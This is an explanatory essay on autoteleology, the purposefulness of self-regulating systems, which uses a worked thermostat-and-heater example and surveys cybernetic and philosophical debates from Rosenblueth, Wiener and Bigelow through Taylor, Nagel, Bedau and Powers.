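# Autoteleology: purpose in self-regulating systems and in their parts

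## How a thermostat, a heater and a room hold a temperature

Autoteleology is purposeful behaviour that a system shows by regulating itself. The standard example is a heated room that stays near 20 °C as the weather changes and people open and close doors, because a thermostat keeps adjusting the heater. The purpose of keeping the room at 20 °C might belong to the thermostat, or to the thermostat, the heater and the room together, since none of them holds a temperature alone. Or it might belong only to the person who set the dial, in which case the equipment has no purpose, however well it works.

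Writers on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, do not always distinguish these candidates. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives a room with a thermostat as the classic simple example of a system with a goal. A few lines later, the entry describes holding the temperature constant as the thermostat's task. This shift from the room to the device is easy to miss, and whether it is harmless depends on how the thermostat, heater and room work together.

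### The word and its neighbours

"Autoteleology" is a rare word with no known author. It adds the Greek for "self" to "teleology", a term that *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) traces to a 1728 Latin treatise by the philosopher Christian Wolff. Wolff used it for the part of natural philosophy that explains the purposes of things. The prefix narrows the subject to purposes that a system serves by regulating itself.

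"Autoteleological" differs in meaning from the more familiar "autotelic", which Merriam-Webster's *Definition of autotelic* defines as "having a purpose in and not apart from itself". Playing the piano purely for the sake of playing is autotelic. A heated room is a good example of autoteleology even though hardly anyone heats a room for the sake of heating it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses a third term, "autotely", for the ability to formulate goals consciously from one's own values, which he attributes to humans and probably to other mammals. A thermostat lacks this ability, and calling its behaviour autoteleological does not imply otherwise.

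A purpose is what an action or a thing is for. A goal is a particular state that a system tends to reach or hold, such as a room temperature of 20 °C. A function is what a part contributes to the working of a whole, as a temperature sensor contributes a measurement. *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection* points out that all three involve a standard of success. Behaviour with a purpose succeeds if it reaches its goal and otherwise fails. A room at 12 °C with its thermostat set to 20 °C seems to have gone wrong in a way that a stone at 12 °C has not, and part of the puzzle is to say what has failed.

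Writers call a system goal-directed if it tends to reach or hold a particular state by compensating for whatever would push it away from it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes a view like this as perhaps the dominant one. Writers disagree about whether compensation is enough to make a system goal-directed.

### What the parts do

The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the arrangement holds steady. A sensor measures it, and a controller compares the measurement with a fixed value, the set point, which in this room is 20 °C. The difference is the error, and the controller sets the heater's power according to it. A household thermostat usually combines the sensor and the controller in one unit on the wall. "Thermostat" here means that unit, though people also use the word for the whole installation.

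A disturbance is an outside influence that would move the controlled variable if nothing opposed it. Examples are cold weather, an open window and a crowd of guests giving off body heat. The engineering text *Proportional-only Offset* calls such an influence a load.

When the room cools a little, the measured temperature drops, the error grows, the controller raises the heater's power, and the extra heat warms the air around the sensor. The cooling has produced an effect that works against it, which engineers call negative feedback. In positive feedback, a change produces an effect that amplifies it. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, each sound comes back louder than it went in and builds into a howl.

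The circuit in the heated room runs from sensor to controller to heater, then through the air of the room back to the sensor. Engineers call the loop closed when the controller's output changes the surroundings and that change returns as its input, and open when the return path is cut.

A servomechanism, in the broad sense, is a machine that uses the measured difference between an actual and a wanted state to reduce that difference. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, starts the history of these machines with Ktesibios of Alexandria, who in the third century BC kept the water in a clock at a constant level, much as the float valve in a toilet tank does. In 1788 James Watt gave the steam engine a governor, a pair of spinning weights that flew outwards as the engine sped up and so reduced the flow of steam.

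### The heated room in numbers

Take a room that loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Its heater is proportional, which means that its power rises in step with the error: 900 watts for each degree by which the room is below 20 °C. Let T be the temperature of the room and A the temperature of the outside air. The room stops warming or cooling when heat comes in exactly as fast as it leaks out:

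900 × (20 − T) = 100 × (T − A)

Multiplying out gives 18,000 − 900T = 100T − 100A, and collecting the terms in T leaves

T = 18 + A/10

When it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 18.5 °C. The error is then 1.5 degrees, so the heater supplies 1,350 watts, which matches the heat the room loses when it is 13.5 degrees warmer than its surroundings. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater supplies 2,250 watts and the room settles at 17.5 °C, so a ten-degree drop outside cools the room by only one degree.

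Suppose the room and its contents store one kilowatt-hour of heat per degree, and the outside air drops suddenly from 5 to −5 °C. The loss jumps from 1,350 to 2,350 watts while the heater still gives 1,350, so the room begins to cool at one degree an hour. By the time it has reached 18 °C, the heater gives 1,800 watts against a loss of 2,300, and the shortfall has halved. At 17.5 °C the heater's output equals the loss and the room stops cooling. The controller never receives any information about the weather. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, the next chapter of *The Things We Do*, makes the same observation about a car's cruise control, which holds a speed without detecting whether a hill, a headwind or a heavy trailer is slowing the car.

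The room does not reach its set point in either kind of weather. Proportional control generally leaves some error, which engineers call the offset. IEEE's *Proportional control* explains that a proportional controller gives no output when the error is zero, so some error has to persist to keep the heater running. In this room the offset is always one tenth of the gap between the set point and the outside temperature, because the ratio of the heater's 900 watts per degree to the room's 100 is 9. If K is that ratio, the offset is the gap divided by K + 1. Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control* derives the same factor for any simple system of this type and notes that it does not depend on how quickly the system responds. Heavy furniture that stores more heat would slow the room's approach to 18.5 °C, but the room would still end there.

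A stronger response shrinks the offset. At 9,900 watts per degree, the room would settle at 19.85 °C with 5 °C outside. But a stronger response also risks instability, as IEEE's page notes. In a real room, heat takes time to reach the sensor, so a heater that responds too strongly can overshoot before the sensor registers the change. The usual way to remove the offset is to add integral action. The controller also accumulates the error over time and keeps raising the power as long as any error remains, so a stable loop settles only at 20 °C.

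The offset matters a little for the philosophy too, because it suggests that a system can have a goal without reaching it. In cold weather, a room under proportional control stays below 20 °C, but the pattern of correction still points to that temperature. The heater gives more heat the further the room falls below 20 °C, and it shuts off when the room reaches it.

The pattern holds only within limits. If the heater can give at most 3,000 watts, it reaches full power when the outside air is about −13 °C, and each further degree of cold outside lowers the room temperature by one degree. On a summer day at 25 °C, the heater is off and the loop does nothing, because a heater cannot cool the room.

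### Sealing the sensor

Suppose we put the sensor in a sealed box that a separate small device keeps at 18.5 °C, and leave the controller, the heater and the room as they are. With 5 °C outside, nothing seems to change. The sensor still reads 18.5 °C, the controller still calculates an error of 1.5 degrees, the heater gives 1,350 watts, and the room stays at 18.5 °C.

Then the outside air drops to −5 °C. The sensor still reports 18.5 °C, so the heater stays at 1,350 watts. That much heat keeps the room 13.5 degrees warmer than the outside air, whatever the outside temperature may be:

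1,350 = 100 × (T − A), so T = A + 13.5

The room therefore falls the full ten degrees, from 18.5 to 8.5 °C, when the loop is open, compared with one degree when it was closed. Other disturbances have similar effects. In the table, the open window raises the heat loss to 150 watts per degree, and the guests add 500 watts of body heat.

| Conditions | Loop closed: heater | Loop closed: room | Sensor sealed: heater | Sensor sealed: room |
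| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 °C outside | 1,350 W | 18.5 °C | 1,350 W | 18.5 °C |
| −5 °C outside | 2,250 W | 17.5 °C | 1,350 W | 8.5 °C |
| 5 °C outside, window open | about 1,930 W | 17.9 °C | 1,350 W | 14.0 °C |
| 5 °C outside, guests in the room | 900 W | 19.0 °C | 1,350 W | 23.5 °C |

In the first row, where the weather is steady, the two arrangements have the same heater power, room temperature and controller reading. Someone who looked only at the thermometer could not tell which room was regulating itself. The difference appears when something disturbs the room, and it is then easy to measure.

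According to *The Things We Do*, a control system controls what it senses by varying what it does. The controller senses the room when the sensor is in the open, but with the sensor in the box it senses only the box, which the heater cannot warm, so it controls nothing. Heylighen and Joslyn, in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define control as maintaining a goal by actively compensating for perturbations. The heater in the sealed room runs at 1,350 watts, but its output doesn't compensate for any perturbation.

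Yet the controller itself is unchanged. It still has a set point of 20 °C and applies the same rule to the same kind of signal. If the purpose of keeping the room warm lay in the controller, the controller should still have had that purpose after the box was sealed, even though it now fails to achieve it. If the purpose lay in the loop, it ended when the box closed, even though on a calm day the room stayed exactly as warm as before. The numbers are consistent with both descriptions, but they rule out the idea that the controller holds the temperature by itself.

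### The ordinary on-off thermostat

Many household thermostats are cruder than the proportional controller and can only switch the heater fully on or fully off. A typical one might switch a 3,000-watt heater on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when it rises to 20.5 °C. The gap between the two temperatures prevents the heater from switching on and off rapidly. When it is 5 °C outside, a room with the same store of heat as before repeatedly warms for about 40 minutes and then cools for about 40 minutes. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater runs for about two hours at a time and rests for about 24 minutes. The heater is therefore on for roughly half the time in the first case and five sixths of the time in the second, but in both cases the temperature keeps rising and falling around 20 °C.

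This is still negative feedback, although the error now switches the heater on or off instead of smoothly varying its power. Sealing the sensor does more damage here. A sensor kept at 18.5 °C always reads below the switching point, so the heater never turns off. With 5 °C outside, the room warms towards 35 °C, even though the controller responds correctly to its input throughout.

### Body temperature

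A warm-blooded animal is the living counterpart of the heated room. In homeostasis, a system holds a variable within limits by its own corrective activity, and body temperature is the familiar example. A person's temperature has to stay between roughly 35 and 40 °C, according to Principia Cybernetica Web. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in the nineteenth century that the body's mechanisms serve to keep its internal environment uniform, and the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon worked out how many of them do so. The Things We Do summarises his finding that the body regulates its temperature by varying its metabolic rate and by sweating or shivering.

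The terms used for the heated room apply fairly well to an animal's body. The controlled variable is the temperature inside the body, cold wind is a disturbance, and shivering produces heat as the heater does. Unlike the heated room, the body can also cool itself, by sweating. The term "set point" fits less well, because an animal has no dial to turn.

Cannon's colleague Arturo Rosenblueth was interested in this likeness between bodies and machines. He wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who had both worked on feedback systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The paper applied the word "purpose" to both bodies and machines.

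## The 1943 claim that feedback machines have purposes

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* is seven pages long and contains no mathematics, yet Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls it central to the foundation of cybernetics. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft device that would forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

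Rosenblueth and colleagues argue by classification. They sort all behaviour with a series of either-or questions, which puts some machines in the same class as a cat chasing a mouse.

### Sorting behaviour

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it. The paper's "behavioristic" method examines only the output and how it depends on the input. It leaves out the object's material and structure, which belong to what the paper calls functional study. Behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a falling stone and a clock both behave. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that such a broad term is of little use unless it is subdivided.

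"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its own output, perhaps from a store that something else filled earlier. It is passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown ball, or stays outside the object throughout, as with a soaring bird. By this rule, a wall thermostat that only switches a heater on and off looks passive, since the heat comes from elsewhere, while a thermostat and a fuel-burning heater together are active.

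Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". Otherwise it is purposeless, or random. A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. When someone lifts a glass of water to drink, the final condition is that the glass is at the mouth.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" in turn divides purposeful behaviour according to whether signals from the goal alter it while it is going on. If they do, it is feedback behaviour, the only kind the paper calls "teleological". A snake striking at a frog is purposeful without feedback, because the strike is probably over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. But the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems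 to contradict the snake example. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a dissertation on purpose in living things, suggests that "feedback" changes its meaning here. A signal from the frog sets off the strike, but signals go on guiding the movement only in teleological behaviour.

Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, without prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which takes one prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may be able to manage higher orders of prediction than other mammals.

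The comparison between animals and machines also produced a medical hypothesis. A machine steering towards a moving light can overshoot, correct too hard, overshoot further the other way and miss the light. Similarly, when patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, try to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" therefore suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. Nahas recounts that Wiener had asked Rosenblueth whether any such condition existed, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor. Wiener had guessed well from machines to patients, which supports the idea that voluntary movement depends on feedback. It gives weaker support to the idea that machines have purposes, because a machine could have the same fault without having whatever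 makes the patient's movement an attempt to drink.

Pickering writes that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. That is accurate for its classes of behaviour, since its thesis is that the same descriptions of behaviour fit both machines and organisms. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that a functional study shows deep differences between the two, in their materials and in how they store and use energy.

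### Why the torpedo and not the clock

Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any specific final condition. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how the gun performs. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and they say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

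*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* calls the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful because of how it works, without claiming that it wants something or gave itself its goal. Edit Rózsahegyi, in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an inner goal, explains this with the example of a gun that goes off by accident. The gun works the same way whether the bullet hits something or flies off into the air, so an account of how it works need not mention a target. When a target comes within range of a homing torpedo, however, the torpedo's whole operation changes, and nobody can explain its course without mentioning the target.

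The difference may not be visible on any one occasion. An unguided torpedo fired straight at an anchored ship may follow the same path as a homing torpedo. Their paths differ only if the ship moves or a current pushes them off course, much as the heated room with the sealed sensor looked normal until the weather changed.

One example in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" causes a problem for this distinction. As a case of purposeful behaviour without feedback, the paper mentions a machine that someone has set to strike a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light. It is hard to see how this differs from a gun that someone has aimed at a lamp. If the gun's behaviour is not purposeful, the machine's should not be either. Feedback alone seems to make a machine's behaviour purposeful, and by the end the paper does make teleological behaviour synonymous with behaviour controlled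 by negative feedback.

This narrower definition also lets them avoid an old difficulty. Teleology had fallen into disrepute, they say, mainly because people took it to involve a cause that comes later than its effect. The torpedo's rudder turns in response to the sound the ship is making now, so the future collision does not have to cause anything.

### Taylor's objections

In October 1950, the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed an attack on the paper, a reply and a rejoinder. In the attack, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the Brown University philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to nearly every term in the definition and complained that it covers too much.

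1. Behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Even a perfectly static object therefore behaves, provided that other things are moving around it.
2. A goal is a final condition in which the object is correlated with something else. The authors never define "correlated", and in ordinary use it means only that two things stand in some mutual relation.
3. Whatever an object does, it ends up in some relation to something.
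4. So any outcome at all could count as the goal, unless we bring in human purposes to pick one out.

Rózsahegyi illustrates this with a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a final position, which has a definite relation in time and space to other things. Nobody supposes that the clock had been working towards eleven o'clock, but the definition of a goal gives no basis for denying it.

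This criticism seems right about the broad class of purposeful behaviour. It has less force against the feedback class, because a clock does nothing to get back to eleven if someone moves its hands. But the 1943 account of feedback is circular, because it explains negative feedback as control by the margin of error relative to a goal, and so cannot use negative feedback to explain what a goal is. Taylor offers a definition that avoids the circle, on which an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This definition is broad enough to cover a falling stone, because the faster the stone falls, the more air resistance opposes its fall. Later writers proposed further criteria to exclude such cases, including the pendulum that Bedau gives as an example of a system without a goal.

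Taylor's other main objection is that people look for things that are not there. If having a purpose means standing in a relation to some object in the surroundings, the object has to be there. As Nahas recounts, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already described the problem in 1918, using the example of a person who hunts for a pin when there may be no pin in the room. The hunt clearly has a purpose, but it is not a response to any particular pin. The problem is worse if purpose depends on feedback, because a missing pin cannot send out signals to guide the search.

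### Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object" and listed what he objected to, including their definition of behaviour, the word "correlation" and the claim that a system may reach a final condition.

According to Nahas, they responded to the charge that their class was too broad by widening it to include passive purposeful behaviour, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. The change has some merit, since a compass needle does swing back to north if someone pushes it aside. But Taylor has the better argument on this point, because the change gives up the rule that purposeful behaviour must be active and brings in just the kind of object that a critic would cite to show that the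 definition is too broad.

They did better on the role of human purposes. One of their examples, which The Things We Do quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver. In either case the car turns when the man turns. Rózsahegyi reports that they also held that a designer's aims are irrelevant to a servomechanism's goal. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound.

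This is a strong reply, because the designers' aims can give the wrong answer about what the machine will do. Suppose the designers want the torpedo to sink enemy ships, and an enemy ship tows a noisemaker a long way behind it. The torpedo heads for the noisemaker. Predicting its course requires knowing which sound it follows, and the navy's hopes don't help with that. This doesn't settle whether the goal is the torpedo's own in any deeper sense. The philosopher Hans Jonas later complained that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out.

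The reply does little to resolve the case of the missing pin. Rosenblueth and Wiener's examples of goals are mostly objects, such as a sound source, a light, and a rabbit that a mechanical dog is chasing. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, whose argument Rózsahegyi summarises, noticed that this doesn't match the 1943 definition, which makes the goal a final condition. A final condition lies in the future and cannot send signals, so whatever guides the torpedo must be an object that already exists. Taylor's objection still applies if that object is the goal.

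But the goal cannot simply be the object either, because Rosenblueth and Wiener themselves allowed for both positive and negative goals. One light-sensitive machine might approach a lamp, and another might avoid the same lamp. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal has to be a relation between the machine and the object, and that the machine's internal structure determines which relation it is.

Thinking of goals as conditions partly answers Taylor's objection. In cold weather the heated room never reaches its set point, so it corrects towards a condition that doesn't exist, and there is nothing mysterious about that. A missing object is harder to explain, but an engineer could build a machine that searches a dark room and would drive up to a lamp if it detected one. Nahas describes a similar argument by Perry, who compared the missing pin to a hypothetical key that would fit an actual lock.

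This answer creates a problem for the behaviouristic programme. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted purpose to be "recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object's structure. But in a room with no lamp, the searching machine could make the same movements as one that merely wanders about. The two differ in what they would do if a lamp were there, which an observer can find out by bringing in a lamp, but not by watching the movements alone.

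### Taylor's rejoinder

Taylor accepted that Rosenblueth and Wiener were right to criticise him for attacking their idea of purpose without giving his own. In his rejoinder, he defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour caused by a desire for something together with a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. This definition handles the pin example, because a belief that there is a pin in the room can cause a search even if the belief is false.

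A driver might use his car to chase a stranger he mistakes for his enemy. In one sense, his purpose is to run down his enemy, but no study of the car's path would reveal this. Another driver might intend only to frighten the man and swerve at the last moment. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem right that the pursuit looks the same whoever or whatever is steering, but Taylor also seems right that when we ask about a person's purpose, we usually want to know more than how the pursuit looks.

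His account is less effective at excluding machines. Taylor uses "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. He says that similar remarks apply to desire. But if a belief requires no thought, someone could say that the controller with the sealed sensor believes the room is at 18.5 °C when it has fallen to 8.5. Taylor would presumably find this absurd, but he would need to argue for that, and his chair example makes it harder to do so.

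He also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since Perry had reviewed a virtually identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry starts from a definition closer to Taylor's, in which an action has a purpose if it occurs because it agrees with what the agent expects. According to Nahas, Perry had doubts about self-correcting devices because a response may restore a balance without occurring in order to restore it. Perry thought it made sense to speak of means and ends only where an animal learns by trying one action after another and keeping the one that works. A thermostat applies the same rule every time, so it does not meet this standard.

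### "May be interpreted"

Much of the dispute is about the phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition. If behaviour is purposeful whenever it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, then purpose might be only a way of describing things. An observer with enough ingenuity could interpret almost any behaviour this way.

Rosenblueth and colleagues grant that the words are vague, and even call the definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because of what happens in voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain sets off the output pathways but does not reproduce a voluntary action. From this they conclude that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. An interpretation of a person's behaviour can then be right or wrong,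 depending on whether it matches the person's actual purpose.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" identifies no corresponding fact for machines. Even its more precise definition of teleological behaviour relies on interpretation, because it refers to an error, which is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". A technician could open the heated room's thermostat and find the set point, which seems to make interpretation unnecessary. But the behaviouristic method rules out opening the unit, so an interpreter has to supply the goal.

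Nahas thinks this may be close to what they intended. On that reading, the study of behaviour deals with purposes and the study of internal organisation deals with causes. These would be two perspectives on the same system, each useful for its own questions, so purpose would depend on a perspective without being arbitrary.

Ranulph Glanville goes considerably further in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004). Second-order cybernetics includes the observer in what it studies. Glanville begins with the ordinary case of an observer outside a system, such as a thermostat or a ship heading for port. The observer distinguishes the system from a state that it seems to aim at, sees the system move towards that state, and connects the two. Glanville argues that this connection generates the sense of purpose, which is "not part of the system". If the observer is instead inside the system,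 affecting it and affected by it, the separation disappears and the observer can no longer tell that there is a goal. Glanville does not deny that a goal may exist in this case, but he holds that we can never know.

Glanville gives a gun firing a shell at a target as an example of a system with a goal, whereas the 1943 paper uses a gun as an example of a machine without purposeful behaviour. They probably disagree because they draw the system's boundary in different places. A gun alone does not follow a moving target, but a gun and its gunner do, and an observer cannot determine from the gun whether to include the gunner.

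Once the boundary is fixed, though, an experiment can show that an observer is mistaken. One observer of the heated room says the equipment is holding the room's temperature steady, and another says it is holding the heater's output steady. Both descriptions fit in constant weather. In a cold spell, however, the heater's output rises sharply while the room cools only a little, so the second observer is wrong.

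The first observer is not quite right either. Suppose that, with 5 °C outside, someone puts a small lamp next to the thermostat, so that the sensor is always three degrees warmer than the rest of the room, and ignore the little heat that the lamp adds to the room as a whole. If T is the room's temperature, the sensor reads T + 3, and the room settles where

900 × (20 − (T + 3)) = 100 × (T − 5), so T = 15.8

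The room has cooled by 2.7 °C, although the weather has not changed. The temperature at the sensor has risen only from 18.5 to 18.8 °C, whereas the lamp would have raised it to 21.5 °C without any correction. The equipment has let the room cool in order to keep the sensor's temperature nearly steady. The controlled variable was always the temperature at the sensor, even if everyone in the building believed otherwise.

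An observer still has some choice about how to describe the result. The numbers would be the same if a wiring fault, rather than a lamp, had added three degrees to the reading. Strictly speaking, the equipment holds a signal steady, and it holds a temperature steady only while the signal is accurate. Glanville could also accept every measurement and still argue that calling the correction a purpose adds something to it. That would be a reasonable position about the word, but it is much weaker than the claim that the observer supplies the goal, because the observer did not supply the 18.8 °C and could not have changed it by describing the room differently.

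The claim about observers inside the system also seems too strong. Someone sitting in the heated room warms the air and feels its temperature, and so is part of the system in Glanville's sense, yet can put a lamp beside the thermostat and see what happens. The case is harder if the occupant turns the dial up whenever they feel cold, because the loop then includes the occupant, and what it holds steady depends partly on what they want. Even then, the occupant may still know the goal, since, as Taylor remarked in his rejoinder, people do not have to wait and watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

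## How a goal differs from a resting state

Putting a lamp beside the thermostat is one way to find out what the equipment holds steady. Similar experiments give similar results with objects that seem to have no goals. If someone pushes a hanging pendulum aside, it swings until friction brings it to rest at its lowest point. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom and goes back there after a nudge. Few people would say that the marble has the goal of lying at the bottom, so reaching an end state, and even returning to it, cannot be enough for having a goal.

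Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. A solution has to exclude pendulums and marbles without excluding everything that settles into a balance. Mammals keep the water content of their blood near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles add it at rates that depend on the current concentration. This is a standard example of a goal-directed system, even though the blood settles into a balance much as the marble does.

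Bedau seems mistaken to also count a frictionless pendulum, whose equilibrium is a steady swing. A push would permanently widen or narrow the swing, so the pendulum would not return to its earlier motion. The problem comes from systems with friction, which lose the energy they gain from a push.

One response is to accept that pendulums have goals too. The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel rejected this because "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and would not distinguish between them. Accepting it would also mean assigning the wrong goals to faulty machines. If the heated room's 3,000-watt heater jams at full power when it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 35 °C and returns to that temperature after someone opens and closes a window. We would have to say that the equipment's goal is now to keep the room at 35 °C, even though it has broken down.

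Another response is that a system has a goal if people take an interest in where it settles. Bedau objects that forms of life nobody has discovered presumably have goals, and that caring a great deal about where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal.

### Many routes to one end

In the 1940s and 1950s, the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed that the mark of goal-directed behaviour is plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. According to Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, Braithwaite's different starting points could be entirely different surroundings, not just different positions. Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, the ability to adjust behaviour when something threatens to keep the system from the end. A woodpecker hunting for grubs has both. It can start at any of several trees, and if one hole is empty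 it drills another.

Much of the appeal of plasticity and persistence is that an observer can test for them without opening the system up. But the marble in the bowl has both. It shows plasticity because it can reach the bottom from any point on the side, straight down or in a spiral, and persistence because a nudge on the way changes its path but not where it stops.

Tugby suggests that defenders of the approach could accept this and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Braithwaite, Nagel, and Rosenblueth and Wiener all thought that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. The marble would then be slightly goal-directed and a homing missile highly so. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it may not rank systems correctly. A marble in a deep bowl returns after any push too weak to throw it over the rim, whereas the heated room stops compensating for further cold once it is about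 −13 °C outside. There is no obvious scale for comparing a push with a cold night, so there is no reason to expect the marble to rank lower.

### Matched responses and independent variables

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) looks instead at how a system's response comes to suit its circumstances. Sommerhoff called the relation between the two "directive correlation", and in outline it has three conditions.

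1. Some earlier event or condition affects both the circumstances and the response.
2. If the earlier condition had been different, within a certain range, the circumstances and the response would both have been different.
3. Each of the resulting pairs of circumstance and response leads to the same later state, which is the goal, but mismatched pairs do not.

In the heated room, the earlier condition is the cold air outside. It makes the room lose more heat, and by cooling the room it also increases the heater's power. The room stays near 20 °C because the extra heat offsets the extra loss. It would get too warm with extra heat on a mild day, and too cold with only the usual heat on a very cold day. In the woodpecker's case, the earlier condition is the position of a grub, which determines where there is food and, through whatever signs the bird picks up, where the bird drills.

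This does not yet exclude the marble. A push to the left moves the marble up the left side of the bowl, and gravity pulls it back to the right. A push to the right has the opposite effect. If gravity instead pulled the marble further in the direction of the push, the marble would never come back. The pull therefore matches the push, much as the heat matches the loss.

Nagel added a requirement, rooted in Sommerhoff's work, that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Within limits, any value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. The marble seems to fail this requirement, because its distance from the centre of a given bowl determines the force with which gravity pulls it back. The heated room seems to meet it, because no law of physics connects a room temperature of 18.5 °C with a heater power of 1,350 watts. If an electrician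 disconnects the heater from the controller, any power can go with any temperature.

On the reading most favourable to Nagel, the criteria give these verdicts:

| System | Plasticity and persistence | Directive correlation alone | Independence as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum with friction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heated room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foraging woodpecker | Yes | Yes | Yes |

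The last column has the answers most people would want. But Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the independence requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau argues that no precise version of it produces these answers.

If the rule is only that at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length changes with air temperature, which does not depend on gravity. If the rule is that two independent forces must bring the system back, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. Requiring the two forces to work together excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water's concentration and not to each other.

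One possible rule is that a system has a goal only if its restoring force is independent of the disturbing one. This excludes a marble in a bowl, but it also excludes a heated room, which stays warm because the heating depends on the heat loss. Nagel therefore amended the rule to disregard any dependence that the system itself brings about. In his example, Watt's governor, the arms can spread to any width at any engine speed until the governor is connected to the engine, so the dependence comes from how the parts fit together and not from a law of nature. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how the parts fit together. Without the sides of the bowl, a push no longer produces a pull back to the centre, so the marble satisfies the amended rule too.

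Bedau is right that the shape of the bowl matters as well as the law of gravity, but a more careful rule could use a difference between the two alterations. Disconnecting the governor removes a separate link, leaving an engine that still runs and arms that can still spin. Slicing off the sides of the bowl leaves no restoring force, and the bowl has no separate link that someone could remove while leaving the push and the pull in place.

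The last version Bedau considers requires that the connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. His counterexample is a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These connections are very indirect, yet the pendulum still has no goal. The example seems decisive against complexity as a criterion, but it is less effective against other structural criteria, because nothing in the contraption measures the bob's position and adjusts anything in response.

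### Predicting what a disturbance would do

Control theorists in psychology, who explain behaviour through feedback loops, have a test for what a system controls. They predict how far a disturbance would move a variable if nothing opposed it, and compare this with how far the variable actually moves. When the outside air becomes ten degrees colder, they predict that the heated room will cool by ten degrees, but it cools by only one. If a variable moves as far as predicted, the system is not controlling it.

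Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, gives the mathematics. The loop gain, G, measures how strongly a change in the sensed variable comes back round the loop, and it is negative if the returning effect opposes the change. If a disturbance alone would move the variable by D, then

actual change = D / (1 − G)

For the heated room, G is −9, the negative of the ratio that set the offset. Dividing ten degrees by 1 + 9 gives the one degree observed.

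Powers applied the same analysis to people. A subject used a stick to hold a short bar of light in place on a screen while a computer disturbed the bar with a smoothly varying random signal. The loop gain was typically at least 30 in size, so the bar moved only about 3 per cent as far as it would have under the disturbance alone.

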